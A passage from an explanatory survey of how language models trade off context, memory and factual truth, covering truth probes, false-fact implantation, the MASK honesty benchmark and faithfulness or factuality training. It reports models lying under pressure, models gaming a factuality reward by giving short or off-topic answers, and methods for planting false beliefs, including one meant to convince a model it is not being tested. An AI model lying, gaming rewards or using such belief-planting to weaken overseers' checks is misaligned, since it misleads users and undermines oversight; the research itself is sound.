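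That probe may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new one on examples that included opposite day, so that it had to identify the factual answer in both settings. The new probe still failed during role-play. In one conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. False answers to questions about the conversation came to score as more factual than true ones, while scores for basic science facts stayed roughly the same. This happened even though Gemma hadn't written its own side of the conversation. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

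Lampinen and colleagues consider these results consistent with a model playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, a probe might score "the Earth is flat" as false before the role-play begins and as true while the model plays someone who believes it.

### Premises that are affirmed, denied or irrelevant

Ordinary text before a statement can also change its score, even without role-play. Schouten and colleagues measured this in four models: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without further training to follow instructions. They used pairs of a premise and a conclusion from two sources. The first source has sentences about pictures that the model can't see, such as the premise that four children are playing in some water and the conclusion that the children are wet. The second source is school science questions. For the question of when New York has its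 shortest period of daylight, one premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

Each conclusion appeared on its own or after a premise labelled "correct", the same premise labelled "incorrect", an unrelated premise, or a string of random characters. The label "incorrect" is the most informative case because it tests whether the model uses the label. If it does, the premise should no longer support the conclusion. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise instead, "correct" and "incorrect" should have the same effect.

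The researchers defined an error score for each possibility. Both use the premise effect, PE, which is the change in the conclusion's score when an affirmed premise comes before it:

PE = p(affirmed) − p(no premise)

E3 = max{[p(negated) − p(no premise)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |[p(negated) − p(affirmed)] / PE|

E3 is zero for a model that takes the premise as stated, and E4 is zero for one that relies on its own view. Suppose a conclusion scores 0.5 alone and 0.9 after an affirmed premise. If it scores 0.5 after the negated premise, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1. If it scores 0.9, E3 is 1 and E4 is 0. If it scores 0.6, E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75. No score after the negated premise makes both zero.

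The table gives results for mass-mean probes on the smaller Llama 2 model. The first three rows are average scores for conclusions that follow from the premise. The last two give the size of the change that irrelevant text causes, as a multiple of the premise effect.

| Measure | Science, probe trained without premises | Science, trained with premises | Pictures, trained without premises | Pictures, trained with premises |
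|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Affirmed premise | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Negated premise | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| E3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| E4 | 1.28 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Random characters | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated premise | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.73 |

On the science questions, the probe results mostly followed the premises as stated. On the pictures, the label made little difference. Under the researchers' scheme, this indicates that the model relied on its own assessment of the premise, but it had no basis for assessing a picture it hadn't seen. More likely, the word "incorrect" had little effect on the activations. Similarly, in Basmov and colleagues' reading tests, ChatGPT often answered as if "might have" were missing.

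Irrelevant text also had a large effect on probe scores. For the probe trained on pictures without premises, random characters changed the score about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect, but random characters still changed the score at least half as much as relevant evidence did. A probe's score may therefore change only because the model has processed more text.

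The researchers found no layer of Llama 2 7B where a probe worked without being affected by premises, so they could not isolate a judgement independent of context. In OLMo's later layers, instruction tuning made the probe's scores depend more on whether the premise was affirmed or negated. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

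Another experiment tested whether the directions affect a model's reasoning by shifting the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in the larger Llama 2 model. The scores of conclusions that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the direction plays some causal part in how the model draws inferences from context, but it doesn't show that the direction represents truth.

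### False facts in training and in the prompt

Researchers can put a false fact in a model's prompt or in its training data and compare how the model treats it in each case. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For the training data, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the fact as true, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method they call synthetic document finetuning. They also tried editing the weights directly, which mostly failed to produce coherent beliefs.

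Some of the facts were plausible events from around the model's knowledge cutoff. Others were scientific errors, either subtle, such as the claim that children dream in black and white, or obvious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers tested generality, robustness and internal representation.

| Test | Example | False fact in the prompt | False fact in training |
|---|---|---|---|
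| Generality | After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model estimates a bakery's maintenance budget | The model usually applies the fact | The model usually applies the fact |
| Robustness | Another model argues against the fact over four turns | The model often abandons the fact | The model usually keeps it unless it is very implausible |
| Standard truth probe | A probe trained on general knowledge scores the false fact and the real one | The false fact usually scores as true | The false fact usually scores as true |
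| Adversarial truth probe | A probe trained partly on other implanted facts looks for false ones | The probe usually detects the falsehood | The probe misses only the most plausible falsehoods |

The standard probe gave similar results for both methods, although the model gave up the prompted facts much more easily. A high score on such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has a stable belief.

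For the adversarial probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they hadn't changed. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. It detected none of the false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and two of the five dated before it.

The model may still believe a false fact that the adversarial probe detects, because the probe partly relied on how "normal" a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text. The model also behaved inconsistently. After training on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

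The new training data also support an implanted fact, so a probe that scores the fact as true matches those data but not reality.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (November 2026) tried to make a single model treat any fact in its prompt the way it treats facts learned in training. Researchers could use such a model in safety tests, for example by convincing it that it isn't being tested. Sutradhar and Roger reported training Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in the prompt, inside a special tag. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

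A response counted as belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. Part of this rise comes from the model no longer citing its source. In a separate comparison on 80 facts, the original model acted on the fact in 30 per cent of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent. A response that attributes the fact to the prompt counts as a failure on this measure, even though attribution lets a model report a false document accurately.

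Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief inside the model using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after the original model read a false fact in the tag, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. After training, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the signal had almost disappeared.

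The original model's reaction seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a standard probe classifies prompted falsehoods as true. But Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and the most persuasive prompts they could find, while this test placed a fact in a tag and counted words. Neither measurement shows whether models in general believe their prompts.

The training also lowered the count when plainly false statements appeared in the system prompt but outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. A developer who relied on this signal to catch false documents would therefore lose much of it.

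In a second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a false fact and never naming the prompt as its source. The original model kept its claim after two rebuttals in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent after the first stage and 55 per cent after the second. But the researchers caution that their main measure of belief is harder to trust after the second stage, which trained directly against it. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

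The results were also weaker in a larger model. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the unseen facts about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so most of its apparent belief was explicit reliance on the tag.

### Choosing a source without judging the truth

The direction that Lou and colleagues use to shift a model between memory and context comes from a calculation much like mass-mean probing. They compare two kinds of prompt. One contains only a question, such as what the capital of France is. The other first states that the capital is Lyon. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when asked alone, including in four paraphrases, but gets wrong after reading the false statement. At the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most in angle, they calculate:

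v = (mean activation for the question alone) − (mean activation for the statement and question)

While the model answers, the intervention adds αv to the activation h at the prompt's last token. A positive α pushes the model towards memory, and a negative α pushes it towards the context. The table shows the effect, in per cent, on questions with swapped names.

| Model | Gives learned answer: normally | Pushed towards memory | Gives passage's answer: normally | Pushed towards context |
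|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

Pushing Gemma to rely more on its memory makes it more truthful on this test because the passages are false. In the charity example, the same push would favour the outdated answer, "Baker", over the correct one on the staff page, "Chen".

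In every pair of examples used to find the direction, the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong, so the direction could track either truth or the source of the answer. To tell which, researchers would also need cases where the passage is right and memory is wrong. A direction that tracks truth would favour the passage in those cases, while one that tracks the source would still favour memory. Developers face the same ambiguity when they edit activations to make answers more factual.

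Some of the effect may not depend on a conflict. Lou and colleagues also calculated directions from passages that agreed with the model's answer or had nothing to do with it. On one dataset, using the original direction to push the model towards memory raised the share of learned answers from 15.9 to 86.5 per cent. The directions from agreeing and irrelevant passages raised it to 72.6 and 74.0 per cent respectively. The original direction may therefore partly reflect the presence of any text before the question.

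Using the direction also makes the model less accurate when there is no conflicting passage. On questions that the model otherwise always got right, accuracy fell to between 80.8 and 98.0 per cent with the push towards memory, and to between 85.5 and 91.7 per cent with the push towards context.

### Honesty and the model's own belief

Anthropic's rule on factual claims requires honesty, which means that a statement agrees with the speaker's own belief, whether or not it agrees with the context, the training data or reality. A model that mistakenly believes the answer is "Tokyo" is therefore honest when it says so. If it instead gives the correct answer, "Paris", just to please the user, its answer is true but dishonest.

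*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that someone accept the statement as true. It treats a model's consistent answer to neutral questions as the model's belief, and doesn't use a truth probe to find it.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each has a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. The model also answers a question about the same fact without pressure, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. It answers this main question three times and, if the answer is yes or no, also answers two related questions, which check that its belief is stable. A judge model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. Comparing the claim made under pressure with the belief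 stated without it measures honesty, and comparing that belief with the correct answer measures accuracy.

In the original results, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some models that lied more would therefore have scored higher on a test of factual knowledge than more honest ones.

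The automatic verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 sampled examples. Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6 per cent of the time. This supports the method, but a model that also answered the neutral questions dishonestly could still go undetected.

Many later models do much better. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, are about 96 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95.3. These scores count every response that isn't a lie, including evasions and cases where the model has no clear belief, so a model that always evaded the question would score 100. Those two categories make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses. If they make up 30 per cent for a model that scores 96, it stated its belief in 66 per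 cent of cases and lied in 4.

In 27 per cent of the private examples, the system prompt gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Because the context supplies the facts, Scale Labs doesn't ask the model what it believes in these cases. It assumes the model believes the context and compares the model's statements with that. This assumption is reasonable for private information the model couldn't have learned in training, such as a company's unpublished sales figures. It would be less safe for well-known facts, since Qwen3-8B showed internal signs of rejecting false claims about them in its prompt.

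## How the choice of standard changes what models are trained to do

Suppose a passage says that water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius, and a user asks for the freezing point. A developer training a model on two answers, 100 and 0 degrees, has to mark one as better. The developer would choose 100 if the standard is context-faithfulness and 0 if it is factuality. Training-data consistency also favours 0, because the training text gives the right figure many times.

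### One pair, two opposite lessons

Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers like the ones marked as better. In the usual method, people rank pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this "reward model" scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains directly on the pairs. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy of the original model gives it π₀. Then:

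g = ln[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − ln[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

loss = −ln σ(βg)

Here σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start, g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the developer prefers "100", and training doubles the probability of "100" and halves that of "0". Then g is ln 4, or 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. If the developer had preferred "0", the same change would have raised the loss to 1.61, so training would have pushed the model toward "0".

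Training on thousands of such pairs would teach a model to copy documents under one labelling and to overrule them under the other. Neither labelling would teach it to tell accurate documents from inaccurate ones, because the passage is wrong in every pair. To teach that, the data must also include accurate passages that correct the model's memory, such as the charity's new staff page.

In practice, a reward model often supplies the labels, and it may apply different standards to different subjects. Zahraei and colleagues tested the public reward model for Tulu 3 on pairs of answers written from templates, one faithful to a document and one not. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4 per cent of pairs about contested political, moral and scientific questions and 95.7 per cent of pairs about hard maths problems, but in only 23.1 per cent of the 104 pairs about altered facts. Training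 on these scores would mostly teach a model to correct a document's facts but follow its mathematics.

They also came close to testing what happens when the labels change. They repeated preference training on an earlier version of Tulu 3 8B that had not yet gone through it, using 1,119 new pairs in which the preferred response was always a faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with. The original model had faithfully summarized 95.7 per cent of the documents it agreed with and 74.1 per cent of those it disagreed with, a gap of 21.6 points. The new training reduced the gap to 10.7 points, mostly because faithfulness to documents the model disagreed with rose to 86.7 per cent. The pairs also differed from the original ones, so the labels may not explain the whole change, and the researchers did not measure whether the model became less safe or less capable.

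### Training and decoding methods that favour the context

Developers can also favour the context without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each token, with and without the document, and exaggerates the difference. If c is the document, x the question and y a possible next token, the new probability is proportional to:

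p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

A larger α gives the document more influence, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answers that Argentina has won twice. Suppose the only possible answers are "two" and "three", with the following probabilities.

| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Weight at α = 1 | New probability |
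|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Three | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.64 |

The document had made the model more likely to answer "three", but not likely enough, and the formula makes up the difference. But it does the same when the document is false. If the water passage raises the probability of "100" from 0.01 to 0.30, the method raises it to 0.95 at α = 1. The formula divides by the probability the model assigns from memory, so it most strongly penalizes the facts the model has learned best.

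The method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent on Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names, and from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent on the original, accurate passages. FLAN-T5 11B had already been trained on those questions, and its score on the accurate passages fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent. These models are old, but researchers are still developing the approach, for example in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

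Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained the preference into the model instead. They built a dataset called ConFiQA from facts about well-known people and places in Wikidata. GPT-4 wrote a true description of each subject, and the researchers replaced the relevant names. In one example, the altered text makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the US president. The question asks who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The "faithful" answer is Komšić, with reasoning based on the altered text, and the "stubborn" answer is Charles III, with reasoning based on the real facts. Context-DPO uses the DPO loss above and always treats the faithful answer as the preferred one.

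The table shows results in per cent for questions that depend on one altered fact. The last two columns give MC2 scores from TruthfulQA, which supplies no document. MC2 is the share of probability a model places on the true options in a multiple-choice list.

| Model | Passage's answer: before | After | True answer: before | After | TruthfulQA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 50.3 | 48.1 |
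| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 44.3 | 12.7 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 40.5 | 11.0 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 43.3 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 61.8 |

The effect carried over to swapped-name passages from a different dataset, where the four trained models gave the passage's answer 89 to 98 per cent of the time. Including rejected answers in the training seems to have been important. When the researchers trained Qwen2 only to imitate the faithful answers, its score barely rose, from 24.0 to 24.8, while a prompt based on Zhou and colleagues' "Bob said" wording raised it to 58.0.

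Bi and colleagues conclude that the training does not harm factuality, because scores on TruthfulQA changed little. That is reasonable for questions asked without a document. But in their results for questions with a false document, the share of Qwen2's answers that were true fell from 43.3 per cent before training to 11.6 per cent afterwards. They count this as an improvement because they judge answers by whether they match the document.

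Later work has reduced the need for human labels. In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) had a model generate its own training examples. Fu reports that Llama-3-8B then recalled the answer given in the context 6.2 per cent better than it did with the best competing method.

### Training that favours factuality

To train models for factuality, developers need to check many answers. Human checking is slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about $2,000 for 505 biographies. The researchers therefore used a program to make the preference pairs. A model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and the program split every biography into claims and scored each claim. In each pair of biographies, the one with the higher average score became the preferred answer.

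The two scoring methods apply different standards. One checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other turns the claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, asks a model for the answer 20 times, and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the score. This method measures the model's confidence in its memory, so it can reward a myth that the model always repeats. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training set.

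| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Biographies, % correct | Medical answers, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Preferences scored by Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| Preferences scored by confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 | 70.4 |

Both methods cut the errors in biographies by more than half, but only training on the Wikipedia scores also produced more correct claims. The evaluation also used Wikipedia, which could have favoured the model trained on those scores. Human checkers, who used Wikipedia as well, confirmed a large gain for an older Llama model, from 58.2 to 84.6 per cent. None of the prompts contained a document, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained models would treat a false one.

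A score for factuality alone can also teach a model to say less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores, and checked the claims by web search. In early experiments, the model learned to give short answers or to change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

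R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weight λ determines how much detail counts, and μ determines how much overall quality counts. For example, one answer might make four claims, all supported, while another makes 24, of which 16 are supported. If the judge rates them equally and λ = 0.1, the short answer scores 0.96 and the long one 0.92. With λ = 0.2, the long answer scores higher, at 1.21 to 1.12. A developer who chooses factuality as the standard must still decide how many errors are acceptable in exchange for more information.

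With this reward, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests, and the answers contained 23 per cent more supported facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It rewards a model for agreeing with facts that the original model could already state and the researchers had verified, so it combines the memory standard with a factual check.

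### Does better factuality make models ignore documents?

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and try to draw out what a model already knows as it answers. Inference-time intervention (ITI) and TruthX shift the model's activations in a direction associated with true answers, which researchers find in much the same way as they build truth probes. DoLa compares the output probabilities from different layers and favours tokens whose probability rises in the later ones. ICD subtracts the probabilities of a version of the model that researchers have induced to hallucinate. Context-aware decoding also subtracts probabilities, but the ones it subtracts reflect the model's memory, which the other methods try to strengthen.

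Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested whether enhancing factuality makes models less likely to follow a document. In their main test, the prompt contains false "edits" to the facts. One prompt names Stan Lee as the creator of the wrestling show WWE Velocity and gives German as the official language of the US. It then asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. The expected answer is German. The table gives the raw scores for Llama-2-7B-chat, because some of the published declines are in percentage points and others are relative to the baseline.

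| Method | TruthfulQA (MC2) | FActScore | Follows edited facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

TruthX gained 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and lost 41.8 on the edited facts. Bi and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence in memory. As evidence, they found that when given an edit, the altered models assigned a lower probability to the new fact and a higher one to the old fact than the original model did.

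The results are weaker evidence of a trade-off between factuality and faithfulness than the title suggests. ITI made the model no more factual on either test, yet the model lost 16.6 points on the edited facts, so some of that loss may have nothing to do with factuality. TruthX's gain was only 1.5 points on FActScore, where the model has to write a biography instead of choosing from a list. In some of the "unfaithful" answers, the model pointed out the conflict. In one, it correctly gave German as the answer "based on the provided context", then added that this was wrong. The models date from 2023, and the methods alter a model as it runs, so the size of the effect may differ in a current model that has learned factuality in training.

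Newer experiments show that training can have side effects in the other direction. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

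The researchers argue that a model that can find useful information in the context during training has less need to store it in its weights. The training answers were correct, so a model can learn to depend on documents even when its labels follow the standard of factuality. Context-DPO's steady scores on TruthfulQA do not necessarily contradict this, because TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead asked new questions from the fields their models were trained on, where a failure to store knowledge would be easier to detect.

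Neither kind of side effect proves that a model must lose one ability to gain the other. A model could learn to follow a passage when asked what the passage contains and to check it when asked about the world, if the training data include both kinds of request.

### Training without a single winner

A developer can train the model to give two answers to the same question. For the water question, it would give 100 degrees as the passage's answer and 0 degrees as its own. This requires two labels for each question, and ConFiQA already has a faithful and a stubborn answer for each of its 18,000 examples. But the stubborn answer is the true one, which a particular model may never have learned. If the second label is meant to represent memory, the developer should get it by asking the model without the passage, since otherwise training rewards the model for guessing facts it doesn't know. Qwen2.5-7B's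 results in *Task Matters* showed that prompting alone may not be enough to get both answers.

Developers can also label the type of task. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common training sets depended on text the user supplied, which may teach models to give that text too little weight. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also cites evidence that instruction training can make models rely less on context when it conflicts with memory. In the 2024 study, researchers used an automatic score to find the examples that did depend on the user's text and marked them with an indicator during training. This improved the models' performance on ordinary reading tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, but it doesn't show that an indicator would make a model switch standards when a passage is false.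 To train a model to switch, a developer would need to pair the same false passages with different instructions, so that the preferred answer is "100" when the user asks what the passage gives and "0" when the user asks about real water.

A third approach is to prefer an answer that reports the conflict, such as "The passage gives 100 degrees, but water freezes at 0." The training data should also include accurate passages where the preferred answer has no warning, or the model may learn to add warnings everywhere. Some models already report conflicts without special training. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3 27B added a separate disclaimer to a faithful summary for 24.4 per cent of the safety-topic documents it disagreed with.

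Stricter instructions can stop models from adding disclaimers to faithful summaries. When the prompt told models to report only the document and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness on social-bias topics fell from 86.9 to 60.6 per cent, because much of its earlier success had come from faithful summaries with disclaimers. A reward that penalised every addition to a summary could have the same effect.

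Rewarding abstention requires a different kind of label. Kalai and colleagues' objection to tests that give nothing for "I don't know" applies to training rewards too. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

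Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is above one half, and a larger penalty for errors would raise that threshold.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and abstains once. With the three-level reward, the average is −0.75, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If abstentions score the same as errors, all four answers get the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. In the experiments, a two-level reward soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved it. Where the group contained a correct answer, the three-level reward made abstention less common over time, so the model wasn't simply learning to refuse.

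The developer still has to decide which answer earns the point. Suppose the developer grades half the training questions against the passage and half against reality, and the prompts don't indicate which. On the water question, a model that can produce both figures has an even chance of giving the one that earns the point, so its expected reward for answering is zero, the same as for abstaining. Adding "according to the passage" to the questions graded against the passage would let the model earn the full point every time.
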